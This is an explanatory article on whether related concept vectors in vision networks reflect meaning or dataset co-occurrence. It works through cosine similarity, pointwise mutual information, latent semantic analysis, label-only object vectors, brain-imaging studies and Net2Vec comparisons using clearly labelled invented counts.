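# Do related visual concepts in vision models reflect meaning or dataset co-occurrence?

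## What does it mean for two visual concepts to be related inside a model?

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and produces a label, an outline around each object, or a list of numbers for other programs to use. Inside the network, every image becomes numbers, and images of related things tend to produce similar numbers. Buses and trucks get similar numbers, but so do some things that have little in common except where people photograph them, such as kites and boats.

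Researchers often treat closeness between two concepts' representations as a sign of what a network has learned about the world. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of methods for locating human concepts inside networks, Schwalbe (2022) counts it as an advantage if a method lets analysts check whether similar concepts have similar representations. But closeness can have more than one source. Sky and sea are related in meaning because both are large natural expanses, but they are also both blue, and most photographs of the sea include sky. If a network places the two close together only because of the photographs, the closeness may rest on a spurious correlation, a regularity in a dataset that a model uses but that fails when the setting changes. For example, a network that detects boats partly by the water around them can miss a boat on a trailer.

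### From an image to a concept vector

A neural network processes an image in a series of steps called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before into a new set, called its activations. In many networks, the activations preserve the rough layout of the image. A layer might divide a beach photograph into a 14-by-14 grid and hold several hundred numbers for each square, so that one list represents a patch of sky near the top and another a patch of sea lower down.

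A list of numbers is also a position in space. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and several hundred fix a point in a space that nobody can picture but that has the same geometry. A concept vector is a direction in that space that stands for a named concept such as "sky". Here, "concept" means any notion that natural language can describe, which is the most common definition according to *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024).

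One way to find the direction is to collect many patches of sky and average their activations. Another is to train a small classifier to tell the activations of sky from those of everything else. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its list of weights is a direction, pointing from "not sky" towards "sky". Researchers call such vectors concept activation vectors, or CAVs. Schwalbe describes two methods from 2018 that much later work builds on. TCAV trains its classifier on whole images that people have labelled as containing the concept or not. Net2Vec trains on single grid positions, using outlines of the region the concept occupies.

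The choice affects what goes into the vector. If the label "sea" covers a whole photograph, then the beach, the boats and the sky are all part of the example. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), the images that best matched an ordinary classifier's vector for "car" were scenes with cars, stretches of road and buildings, while a vector fitted with outlines matched shiny car parts.

A model learns from training images, and a researcher later uses labelled probing images to find concepts in it. Co-occurrence means that two concepts appear in the same image more or less often than chance would predict. Co-occurrence in either set of images can affect how related the concepts seem. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, 2026) tested networks on objects cut out of their backgrounds, so each probing image held one object and no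 surroundings. Kites, surfboards and boats still formed a small cluster in a network called DINO. Surroundings in the probing images cannot explain this cluster, so co-occurrence in the training images is the likely source, although a surfboard and a boat also have a similar shape.

To compare two concept vectors, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity. They multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together:

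cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it. Suppose a layer held four numbers per position, and the sky vector were (2, 0, 1, 0) and the sea vector (2, 0, 0, 1). The products of the matching numbers add up to 4 and each vector has length √5, so the cosine is 4/(√5 × √5), or 0.8.

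Whether a cosine of 0.8 is high depends on what else the layer contains. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) fits several vectors for each concept, each against a different random set of images, and averages the cosines between them. This average shows how similar vectors for the same concept are. If two sky vectors have a cosine of only 0.8, then a sky–sea cosine of 0.8 means that the method barely distinguishes the two concepts. If the sky vectors have a cosine of 0.99, the same sky–sea cosine indicates a clear difference between the concepts.

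### Four explanations of a similar sky and sea

A high cosine similarity between two concept vectors fitted in the same network has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

The simplest way for two visual concepts to be related inside a model is by looking alike. Patches of sky and calm sea are both blue, smooth and wide, so a layer that responds to colour and texture will produce similar activations for them. In some networks, appearance can outweigh meaning. *Do Vision Models Encode Object-Level Semantic Relatedness?* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2017; the current version covers models from as late as 2023) tested twenty networks on sets of three images, such as a banana, an apple and a school bus. A network passed if its activations placed the banana closer to the apple than to the bus, which is also yellow. On one collection of 400 such triplets, three networks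 trained without labels passed about 44% of the time, which is below the 50% expected by chance. The best network passed 86% of the time, so appearance does not dominate in every network.

A second possibility is direct co-occurrence. Sky and sea appear together in seaside photographs, so the vector for each may come to include part of the other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports this kind of overlap, known as entanglement, in concept vectors fitted to photographs of celebrities' faces. The vectors for "beard" and "mustache", which often appear on the same face, point in similar directions. Those for "mustache" and "makeup", which rarely appear together, are among the pairs that point in opposite directions. The paper attributes both patterns to correlations in the dataset, because each vector comes from a separate classifier with no information about the other concepts. The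 beard and mustache pair is weak evidence by itself, since the two are also similar in kind and appearance. The mustache and makeup pair is stronger evidence, because if the two concepts merely lacked resemblance, their vectors would more likely be near a right angle than opposed.

Sky and sea could also be close because they appear with the same third objects, such as boats, birds or a horizon. Two things can share such companions even if they rarely appear together. A gas hob and an induction hob seldom share a kitchen, but both sit under pans and beside kettles. Linguists have long made the same distinction for words. Lecture slides from IIT Kanpur, which credit the distinction to Schütze and Pedersen (1993), give "wrote" and "book" as words that occur near each other, and "wrote" and "said" as words with similar neighbours. The distributional hypothesis holds that a word's neighbours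 reveal its meaning. Whether it carries over to images is a separate question.

Finally, two concepts can be related because they are of the same kind. Computer vision researchers divide the visible world into things, which have a characteristic shape, and stuff, such as sky, grass and water, which does not. Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari (2016), in *COCO-Stuff*, added outlines of 91 stuff classes to the 164,000 everyday photographs in the COCO dataset. Drawing on earlier work, they describe stuff as amorphous, highly variable in size, not normally counted, and without distinct parts (a piece of grass is still grass). Stuff covers 69.1% of the labelled pixels in the dataset. The class list in MMSegmentation's *Source code for mmseg.datasets.coco_stuff* has separate labels for "sea", "sky-other" and "clouds", so the dataset could be used to study sea and sky. Caesar and colleagues measured where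 stuff regions lie in photographs, but not how closely together a network represents them.

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if we changed one feature of the photographs, in both the training and probing images, then retrained the network and refit both vectors. The table shows what should happen to the sky–sea cosine if each explanation were the whole truth.

| Explanation | Sea becomes brown and choppy | Boats, birds and horizon no longer appear with both | Sky and sea never share a photograph |
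|---|---|---|---|
| Shared appearance | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Direct co-occurrence | Stays | Stays | Falls |
| Shared companions | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Shared kind | Stays | Stays | Stays |

If the similarity comes from shared kind, the bottom row predicts no change in any column. But a similarity that survives all three changes could also reflect a fourth feature that nobody altered, such as the position of both regions behind everything else. A fair test therefore also needs a positive prediction. If kind matters, sky should also lie close to grass, snow and sand, which aren't blue and aren't usually found among boats.

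Real photographs do not permit such clean changes either. The horizon is the line where sky and sea meet, so separating sky from sea also removes the horizon. If a researcher changes only the probing images, an unchanged cosine similarity does little to rule out co-occurrence as the cause, because the network may have learned during training that the two appear together.

### Measuring co-occurrence

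Two of the four explanations depend on how often concepts appear together, so they need a way to measure co-occurrence. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019) describes the simplest one, which adds one to a pair's count for each image that contains both classes. The count ignores where the objects are in the image, although the paper notes that a spatial weighting would be possible.

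Raw counts favour whatever is common. A lecture from Princeton University makes the point with text: "the" appears near "cherry" very often and reveals nothing about cherries, while "pie" is informative. Sky has much the same role in outdoor photographs that "the" has in English. The usual remedy is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

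PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

p(x) is the share of images that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. With a base-2 logarithm, PMI is measured in bits. A PMI of 0 means the pair occurs as often as expected by chance, 1 bit means twice as often, and -1 bit means half as often.

All counts in this example are invented. In a collection of 1,000 images, 500 contain sky, 200 contain sea and 50 contain a boat. The pairs occur as follows.

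| Pair | Images with both | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky and sea | 180 | 100 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| Boat and sea | 45 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.17 |
| Boat and sky | 40 | 25 | 1.6 | 0.68 |

Sky appears in 0.5 of the images and sea in 0.2, so if they were independent, both would appear in 0.1 of the images. The actual share is 0.18, which gives a PMI of log₂(0.18/0.1), or about 0.85. Sky and sea appear together four times as often as boat and sea, but boat has a much higher PMI with sea than sky does, because boats are rare and nearly always appear with sea.

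Sky and sea have a PMI of only 0.85 bits, even though 90% of the sea images contain sky. Sky is in half of all the images, so nothing can occur with it more than twice as often as it would by chance, and no PMI with sky can exceed 1 bit. The pair is close to that maximum, so the gap between 0.85 and 2.17 doesn't mean that sky and sea are only loosely connected.

The same counts show how hard it is to separate direct co-occurrence from shared companions. Boat has a positive PMI with both sky and sea, but its association with sky comes from sea. Of the 50 boat images, 45 have sea and 40 have sky, so at least 35 have both. Only 5 boat images lack sea, so boats appear in at most 1.6% of the 320 images with sky and no sea, compared with 5% of the whole collection. When two concepts share most of their images, they also share most of their companions, and a table of pairs cannot show whether the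 direct co-occurrence or the shared companions came first.

Dataset labels also limit what co-occurrence counts can measure. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) notes that the original COCO labels omit background regions such as sky and grass, even though these often provide the context for recognising an object. Counts based only on those labels would include boats and surfboards but leave out the sky above them.

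### Taxonomic and contextual relations

Psychologists and linguists distinguished kinds of relatedness before computer vision researchers studied it. Taxonomic relations hold between things of the same kind, such as dog and cat, while contextual relations hold between things found in the same setting, such as bed and pillow. *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* (2020) defines taxonomic relations by common features and functions, and contextual relations by co-occurrence in any sort of context. It treats thematic relations, in which two things have complementary roles in an event, as a narrower group of contextual relations. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) gives coffee and mug as an example of a thematic relation, and describes words as taxonomically similar when one can replace the other in many contexts.

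Sky and sea are hard to classify as either the same kind of thing or thematically related. They belong to the same kind if the kind is as broad as "stuff" or "large natural region", but they fail the substitution test. Replacing the dog on a sofa with a cat still gives an ordinary photograph, while replacing the sky with sea does not. Their contextual relation is easier to establish, but it is not thematic in the narrow sense because they do not interact the way coffee and a mug do.

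These definitions also complicate the choice between meaning and co-occurrence. If contextual relations exist by virtue of co-occurrence, then a network that places boat near sea because they appear together has captured a real relation, which most people would call part of what a boat is. An objection to co-occurrence therefore has to distinguish regularities in the world, such as boats floating on water, from those found only in the dataset, which could arise if photographers prefer to take pictures of boats under a clear sky. PMI does not distinguish them, because each co-occurrence adds one to the count whichever kind it is.

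Images might be more useful than text for distinguishing concepts of the same kind from concepts that share a context. *Learning Functional Distributional Semantics with Visual Data* (2022) observes that coffee and cup are related but not similar, that co-occurrence in text generally reflects relatedness, and that visual features might reflect similarity more directly. This is plausible for a cup and a mug, which look alike because they have the same function. It helps less with sky and sea, whose shared colour is unrelated to any shared function.

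Even a classification by kind can include information about context. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues give the example of grouping dogs and cats as "pets", which makes it easier to predict that they will appear with people than a zoological classification would. A network that learned the category "pet" would learn something about what kind of animals these are and something about where they tend to be found, and there may be no fact about which of the two it "really" learned.

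### Why the score cannot choose

In the four-number layer from earlier, sky is (2, 0, 1, 0) and sea is (2, 0, 0, 1). If the first number responds to smooth blue surfaces and the second to boats and a horizon, the cosine of 0.8 comes entirely from appearance. In another network whose numbers respond to the same features, sky might be (0, 2, 1, 0) and sea (0, 2, 0, 1). The cosine is still 0.8, but it comes entirely from co-occurrence. A third network could divide the overlap evenly between the two numbers and also score 0.8. If the sea turned brown, the cosine would drop to 0 in the first network and stay at 0.8 in the second, but we can't tell the networks apart from the original score alone. A real layer has hundreds of unlabeled numbers, and a single one often responds to several unrelated features.

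A high PMI shows that the photographs contained a regularity a network could have learned from, but not that this network did. The PMI of sky and sea would still be 0.85 bits if the network responded only to colour.

Comparing several pairs can rule out some explanations if the pairs differ in the right respects, but many do not. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, fitted a separate concept vector for each image and found that the vectors for car, bus and truck overlapped in an early layer of the object detector DETR. Cars, buses and trucks look alike, belong to the same kind, and appear on the same roads beside the same traffic lights, so all four explanations predict the overlap. Sky and a blue car would be a better comparison because they share a colour but are different kinds of thing. Sky and grass would also be better,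 since they are the same kind of thing in different colours, although grass, like a car, usually has sky above it in photographs.

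## How much of meaning can co-occurrence alone recover?

To find out how much co-occurrence could contribute to a network's map of concepts, researchers can build a map from co-occurrence alone. Several research groups have done this with photographs in which people had named the objects. They ignored the pixels and used only the lists of names, computing a vector for each object from the other objects around it. If oranges end up near lemons on such a map, the calculation can't have used their round shape.

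### From words to objects

The idea comes from the distributional hypothesis, the linguists' claim that a word's neighbours reveal its meaning. Sadeghi, McClelland and Hoffman (2015), in *You shall know an object by the company it keeps*, give the example of "orange" and "lemon", which tend to occur in sentences with "squeeze", "peel" and "juice". Their title adapts a line by J. R. Firth, whom textbooks usually credit with the idea alongside Zellig Harris. Brunila and LaViolette (2022) read both linguists closely and found that their theories of meaning differ in many ways. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, lists meaning and distribution as separate ways a language might be structured, which leaves open how far one reveals the other.

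Sahlgren, in *The distributional hypothesis*, applies the distinction between direct co-occurrence and shared neighbours to models of text. Counts of direct co-occurrence give syntagmatic relations, such as "peel" and "orange", while shared neighbours give paradigmatic relations, such as "orange" and "lemon". Sahlgren also argues that, under the assumptions of the distributional approach, its representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning. This claim is limited to how words work in a language, so it doesn't cover the ability to recognise a lemon.

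Treder, Mayor-Torres and Teufel (2020), in *Deriving Visual Semantics from Spatial Context*, restate the hypothesis for images: objects that appear in the same spatial context are semantically related. They treat sky and rivers as objects too, so these get vectors just as towels do. They also accept that the relation depends only on proximity, so toilet paper and a toothbrush count as related because both are in the bathroom, even though their functions are very different.

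### From a table of counts to a vector

Both Treder and colleagues and Sadeghi and colleagues used latent semantic analysis (LSA), a method developed for text. For the invented collection of 1,000 images, LSA starts with a table that has one row for each object and one column for each image, with a 1 where the image contains the object and a 0 where it doesn't. The row for sky has 500 ones, the row for sea has 200, and both rows have a 1 in 180 of the columns. The cosine between the rows is therefore 180/√(500 × 200), or 0.57. For boat and sea it is 45/√(50 × 200), or 0.45.

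These rows are very long and mostly empty, so LSA compresses them with a technique called singular value decomposition:

X ≈ O Λ Sᵀ

X is the original table. O has one short row per object, S has one short row per image, and Λ lists how much each dimension contributes to the table, from largest to smallest. The analyst keeps only the first few dimensions. Three objects give at most three dimensions. If we keep two and multiply each by its value in Λ, sky becomes (21.8, 4.8), sea (10.4, -9.4) and boat (2.5, -3.2).

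Dropping the smallest dimension barely changes the cosine between sky and sea, from 0.57 to 0.58, but raises the cosine between boat and sea from 0.45 to 0.99. Boats are rare, so that dimension held mostly what was particular to boats, and without it the vectors for boat and sea point in almost the same direction. Compression can reveal a relation that raw counts understate, but it can also make a rare object hard to distinguish from its usual setting. Real analyses keep far more than two dimensions and first reduce the weight of very common objects.

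Lüddecke, Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional semantics of objects in visual scenes in comparison to text*, used a simpler method, averaging each object's contexts across the dataset. In the invented collection, 36% of the sky images contain sea and 8% contain a boat, so the vector for sky is (0, 0.36, 0.08), with the columns in the order sky, sea, boat. The vector for sea is (0.90, 0, 0.225) and the vector for boat is (0.80, 0.90, 0). Each vector contains a zero because this version leaves an object out of its own context. Lüddecke and colleagues also tried including the object, which replaces each zero with a 1 and greatly changes the cosines between the vectors.

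| Pair | Object left out of its own context | Object included in its own context |
|---|---|---|
| Sky and sea | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Boat and sea | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Boat and sky | 0.73 | 0.72 |

When the object is left out, only shared companions can raise the cosine. Sky and sea score close to zero because the only companion they could share in this example is the boat, while boat and sky score 0.73 because both often appear with sea. When the object is included, direct co-occurrence also counts, and sky and sea become the most similar pair. The difference would probably be smaller in a dataset with hundreds of labels, where sky and sea would have many more companions, such as birds and sand. But "similar by co-occurrence" can still refer either to shared companions alone or to shared companions and direct co-occurrence combined, even for the same photographs.

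### What vectors built from labels recover and miss

Sadeghi and colleagues applied LSA to 15,875 photographs that a single person had labelled, which kept the vocabulary consistent. They excluded objects that appeared in fewer than ten images and reduced each of the remaining 921 to a 70-dimensional vector. Items of clothing had similar vectors, as did vehicles, kitchen appliances and fruits. The data didn't identify oranges or lemons as fruit, so this grouping came from the scenes in which they appeared.

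Furniture did not form a group, because desks are in offices and dressers are in bedrooms. The dresser was somewhat related to all the items of clothing, and the cooking appliances were somewhat related to the fruits. Farm animals were related to fences and gates, but the elephant was not. These links make sense, but they all join things of different kinds.

The study compared similarities among 122 objects in scenes with similarities based on properties that students had listed for each object, such as "lemons are yellow", and with similarities from LSA on 87 million words of British text. The scene similarities, which came from about 270,000 labelled objects in photographs, had a correlation of 0.29 with the property-based similarities, slightly higher than the 0.23 for the text. However, a correlation of 0.29 means that the two sets of similarities share only about 8% of their variance.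 Sadeghi and colleagues chose the number of dimensions partly to maximise this match, so the figure may be a little high.

The correlation also varied by type of property. It was 0.18 for perceptual properties, 0.20 for functional ones and 0.30 for encyclopaedic ones, which include statements such as "found in kitchens". The vectors therefore agreed most with the category that includes objects' locations and least with the one that covers their appearance.

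The definition of context also matters. Treder and colleagues compared object vectors based on whole scenes with vectors based on touching objects. They kept 1,140 kinds of object in 19,290 images from ADE20K, a dataset in which annotators labelled every pixel. To find touching objects, they expanded each object's outline by three pixels and recorded what it then overlapped. They trained both sets of vectors with Skipgram, which learns vectors by predicting context. The table lists the three nearest neighbours of each object they examined.

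| Object | Nearest neighbours, whole scene | Nearest neighbours, touching objects |
|---|---|---|
| Towel | Countertop, screen door, shower | Towel rack, towel ring, towel radiator |
| Bicycle | Entrance, street sign, stall | Bicycle rack, parking meter, sidewalk |
| Pen | Paintbrush, sandpit, scotch tape | Notepad, stapler, paper |

The narrower context gives tidier results, but most are things that support the object or that people use with it. Neither list for bicycle includes another vehicle. Treder and colleagues describe the analysis as a proof of concept, and three objects are too few to show how often this happens. They tested scenes more thoroughly and found that indoor, urban and natural scenes formed separate clusters. They suggest that the urban and natural clusters partly overlapped because both kinds of scene contain objects such as sky, sun and mountains.

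Lüddecke and colleagues compared their vectors with human ratings. They used 82,081 photographs from COCO, with labels for 80 everyday objects, and asked 20 people to rate 250 pairs of these objects for similarity and relatedness. The label-only vectors, with each object left out of its own context, had a rank correlation of 0.467 with the similarity ratings and 0.489 with the relatedness ratings. Agreement between individual raters was 0.544 for similarity and 0.659 for relatedness. This comparison somewhat favors the vectors, because they were scored against the average of all 20 raters, which is less noisy than any one person's ratings.

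The study's main conclusion is that images and text are about equally powerful sources of context, but this depends on vectors that include more than object labels. They add the activations of a network that processed each photograph with the object blacked out, so they also capture the appearance of the surroundings. Labels alone recovered much less meaning, but adding the activations raised the correlations to 0.702 and 0.744 on a subset of 165 pairs, compared with 0.707 and 0.742 for word vectors trained on 100 billion words of news.

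About 53% of the label-only vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to the same broad COCO category, such as animal, vehicle or kitchenware. These matches don't necessarily show taxonomic knowledge, because a category like "kitchenware" partly describes where objects are found. Lüddecke and colleagues acknowledge that image contexts also help little with abstract concepts. On a general vocabulary test that included words such as "art" and "smile", their richer vectors scored 0.431, compared with 0.776 for the news vectors.

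### Two kinds of relation in the mind and brain

The mix of successes and failures fits the distinction between taxonomic and thematic relations. *Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Systems* (Mirman, Landrigan and Britt, 2017) gives dog and bear as a taxonomic pair and dog and leash as a thematic one. In *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations*, people's ratings of thematic relatedness rose with the words' LSA similarity but correlated only marginally with shared features.

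Researchers disagree about whether the brain has separate systems for taxonomic and thematic relations. According to *A Pupillometric Examination of Cognitive Control in Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Memory*, the strongest evidence for two systems comes from cases in which brain damage impairs taxonomic knowledge but spares thematic knowledge, or the reverse. In the rival theory, a single hub integrates all the information, and a control system selects what a task requires.

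Bonner and Epstein (2021), in *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics*, asked whether the brain's response to an object reflects the objects it usually appears with, even when none of them are present. They trained a model called object2vec on the ADE20K labels to represent each object as a vector of eight numbers. Four people then viewed 810 pictures of single objects in a brain scanner, ten from each of 81 categories. The objects appeared on meaningless textures, and the viewers' only task was to press a button when an object looked warped, so they had no reason to think about where it belonged.

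Bonner and Epstein fitted a linear model for each small volume of brain tissue to predict its response from the eight numbers. They fitted each model on eight-ninths of the categories and tested it on the rest, so it could not succeed by memorising the response to a category such as boats. They also chose the background textures so that the co-occurrence vectors were almost uncorrelated with the features of an image-recognition network, making it less likely that simple visual features explained the result.

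Object2vec predicted responses best in the front part of the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds strongly to scenes. About 2 in 10,000 random shuffles of the categories gave a result that good. In the lateral occipital region, which responds to objects, object2vec did no better than chance (p = 0.40), while word vectors trained on news text predicted the responses well (p = 0.0002).

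Bonner and Epstein suggest that word vectors contain more taxonomic information and object2vec more thematic information, which would mean that the two regions specialise in different relations. But things of the same kind also tend to have similar shapes, and they say their data can't separate the two explanations. Ratings of how large objects are and how often they move further complicate the interpretation, because they predicted responses better than object2vec in most of the scene region. Object2vec did better only towards the front of the region and just beyond it. With four participants, the experiment gives good evidence that brain responses to isolated objects carry information about context, but weaker evidence about how the brain organises that information.

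### Why a sensible map does not rule out co-occurrence

Researchers often plot a network's concepts in two dimensions and check whether the groups make sense. Finding fruits in one corner and vehicles in another doesn't show that the network has learned what fruits and vehicles are, because Sadeghi and colleagues obtained both groups from lists of labels. The groups would look the same whether a network had learned what fruits are or only that they appear together in kitchens.

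The label studies don't show that networks work this way. They also make the task easier, because people had already divided each photograph into objects and named them. A network that starts from pixels has to identify an orange before it can learn what oranges appear with. Once the objects are known, though, the regularities are not hard to learn. In the Göttingen study, the scores for COCO stopped improving after about 1,000 of the more than 600,000 available object contexts.

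The relations that label-only vectors miss are more informative than the ones they recover. If a network groups desks with dressers, shared appearance or kind is a more likely explanation than co-occurrence within scenes. If it places dressers near shirts, neither appearance nor kind explains the grouping. Sky and sea are a less informative pair because either appearance or co-occurrence could explain why they are close.

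### Regularities of the world and of the dataset

Regularities in the world can come from physics or from custom. Lüddecke and colleagues point out that physics constrains scenes much as grammar constrains sentences; for example, a chair can't stand on the ceiling. Desks are in offices only because people put them there, but that is still a fact about the world.

How often sky and sea appear together in photographs depends on both the world and the photographer. Every open sea has sky above it, so the 20 sea images without sky in the invented collection must be the result of framing, perhaps because the photographer pointed the camera down at the waves. Sky and sea therefore appear together less consistently in the photographs than in the world. Their PMI also depends heavily on what else is in the collection. If we added 1,000 indoor photographs containing neither sky nor sea, sky would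 be in 25% of the images, sea in 10% and both in 9%. The PMI would rise from 0.85 to log₂(0.09/0.025), or 1.85 bits, even though nothing about the seaside had changed. The averaged vectors of Lüddecke and colleagues would stay the same, since each uses only the images that contain the object.

A correlation can reflect a real regularity of the world and still be spurious. Knowing that boats float on water helps in guessing where to find one, but not in recognising a boat in a car park. To call a correlation spurious, we therefore need to know what the model will use it for, as well as where it came from.

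### Does context belong to meaning?

The best case for treating context as part of meaning comes from psychological experiments. *Thematic relations in adults' concepts* (2001) reports ten experiments on relations such as the one between cake and candles. When these relations were meaningful and salient, they influenced how adults sorted items, made inferences about them, and judged category membership. The last finding is the most relevant because it suggests that adults don't judge what category a thing belongs to by the thing alone. The study concludes that knowledge of scenes and events has a role in adults' concepts.

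People also use context to decide what to do with an object. Lüddecke and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup, which people treat differently on a table among guests than in a sink full of dirty dishes. If the link between boat and sea is part of knowing what a boat is, removing it would make a network's representation worse.

The reply is that people and networks must still recognise a concept when its context is absent, as with the boat on a trailer. Bonner and Epstein cite earlier work in which people were slower and less accurate at recognising objects in odd places, such as a pig in a cathedral. But if a concept consisted only of its context, people could not recognise the pig there at all.

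Vectors built from annotations can relate "boat" to "sea" and "harbour", but they contain nothing that connects any of these labels to a picture. Lüddecke and colleagues link this limitation to the symbol grounding problem, the argument that symbols can't get their meaning solely from other symbols, and note that it applies to image labels as much as to words.

The reply refutes the claim that a concept is only its context, but not the weaker claim that context is part of it. A network can fit both the reply and the weaker claim if it represents an object and its usual setting in a way that lets it use one without the other. A high cosine similarity between its vectors for sky and sea is compatible with that. In the invented collection, 20 images show the sea with no sky and 320 show the sky with no sea. A network that labels both sets correctly must be using something besides the presence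 of the other concept.

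## Which relations appear when concepts are read out of a network?

Label lists show how much of a concept map co-occurrence can produce by itself, but not which relations a trained network represents. To find these relations, researchers fit a vector for each concept in the same layer and check which vectors are close together. The result depends heavily on the fitting method. In one layer of one network, the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "cat" with one method and "muzzle" with another.

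That network is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) fitted vectors in it for more than a thousand concepts and compared them much as linguists compare word vectors. AlexNet is small and old by current standards, but later work still uses their method as a baseline.

Each convolutional layer of AlexNet consists of filters, each of which responds to one pattern and produces a map of how strongly that pattern appears at each position. The last of these layers has 256 filters, each with a 13-by-13 map. Filters rarely match concepts one to one. For example, one filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the last convolutional layer, a weighted combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of concepts when outlining them, and for 88% when detecting whether an image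 contained them.

Fong and Vedaldi took their probing images from Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. They used 1,189 of its concepts. Only 682 of these have outlines, because scenes and textures are labelled only for the whole image.

### Fitting a vector to a region or to a whole image

To fit a region-level vector for "sea", Fong and Vedaldi first reduce each filter's activations to on or off. A filter counts as on at a position if its activation there is among the top 0.5% of all its activations across the dataset. The concept vector has one weight per filter, and the prediction at each position is:

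M = σ( Σₖ wₖ × [Aₖ > Tₖ] )

Aₖ is the activation of filter k, Tₖ is its threshold, wₖ is its weight, and the bracket is 1 if the filter is on and 0 if it is off. The function σ squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the weights that give the highest value of this score, added up over the pixels:

α × M × L + (1 − α) × (1 − M) × (1 − L)

L is 1 inside the outline of the sea and 0 outside it, so the score rises when predictions are high inside the outline and low outside it. α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If sea covers 30% of its images on average, each sea pixel has a weight of 0.7 and every other pixel 0.3, so a large background doesn't outweigh a small concept. Training uses only images that contain the concept.

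For an image-level vector, the prediction is a single number for the whole photograph:

f = σ( b + Σₖ wₖ × mean(Aₖ) )

Here mean(Aₖ) is the filter's average activation over all positions, and b is a constant that training also adjusts. The loss is −log f if the image contains the concept and −log(1 − f) if it doesn't. Training samples images with and without the concept equally often.

An image-level vector therefore depends on everything in the photograph. If a boat covers 4 of the 169 positions, about 98% of the averaged positions show something else.

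### Neighbours by region and by image

The table gives the five nearest concepts for four examples, with their cosine similarities.

| Concept | Region-level neighbours | Image-level neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73, ear 0.72, tail 0.72 | Muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52, nose 0.47, torso 0.44 |
| Wheel | Bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54, wheelchair 0.53, water wheel 0.48 | Headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52, road 0.51, license plate 0.49 |
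| House | Building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56, bandstand 0.54, watchtower 0.52 | Path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54, chimney 0.53, earth 0.52 |
| Bedroom | None (no outlines) | Headboard 0.90, bed 0.85, pillow 0.84, footboard 0.82, shade 0.74 |

Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the region-level vectors group things of similar category, while the image-level vectors group parts of the same whole. The image-level neighbours of "wheel" and "house" also include surroundings such as roads and paths.

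The contrast between region-level and image-level neighbours isn't consistent. Muzzle is as close to dog at the region level as at the image level, and the image-level neighbours of "house" include two other kinds of house, the dacha and the hovel. "Bedroom" has the most obviously contextual list, but there is no region-level list to compare it with. A scene also consists largely of its furniture, so a bedroom's closeness to a headboard is less surprising than a dog's closeness to a sofa would be.

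Fong and Vedaldi give better evidence in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, where they plot the vectors of 20 everyday classes in two dimensions. In the region-level plot, the animals form one group and the vehicles another. In the image-level plot, these groups split by setting. Birds lie near airplanes, though this could reflect their similar outlines as well as their shared background. Sheep, cows and horses lie apart from cats and dogs, which people mostly photograph indoors. Setting is the more likely reason for this second separation, because a cat resembles a sheep about as much as a dog does.

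The image-level vectors were closer than the region-level vectors both to WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by kind, and to word vectors trained on Wikipedia text. This doesn't fit the account above, because region-level vectors should agree better with WordNet if they captured kind. The comparison adds up the squared differences between two tables of cosines, so the score depends on the general level of similarity as well as the pattern. The result doesn't refute the contrast between the two methods, but it is a reason not to equate region-level neighbours with taxonomic relations.

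### Why the two methods disagree

The most likely reason is that the two methods are trained on different images. This is an inference from the formulas, and Fong and Vedaldi did not test it. In the invented collection of 1,000 images, the region-level vector for sea is trained on the 200 images that contain sea, and 180 of those also contain sky. Sky pixels fall outside the sea outline, so they count as "not sea". Filters that respond to any smooth blue surface therefore help little, and training gives more weight to filters that respond to sea but not to sky.

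The image-level vector is trained on all 1,000 images. Sky is in 90% of the images with sea and 40% of the images without it, so filters that respond to sky help predict sea. Such correlations can tilt the vector for sea towards sky.

At region level, the opposite effect can be extreme. In the four-number layer used earlier, sky had activations (2, 0, 1, 0) and sea had (2, 0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. A vector that separates sky from sea needs only the two numbers on which they differ, so it could be (0, 0, 1, −1). The vector that separates sea from sky would then be (0, 0, −1, 1), and their cosine is −1, because neither vector includes the smooth blue surface that made the activations similar.

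This holds for any layer if the photographs show only sky and sea. Whatever is inside one outline is then outside the other, so swapping the labels reverses the sign of every weight. Real photographs also contain sand and boats, which would make the cosine less extreme, but sky pixels labeled "not sea" still tend to push the vectors apart.

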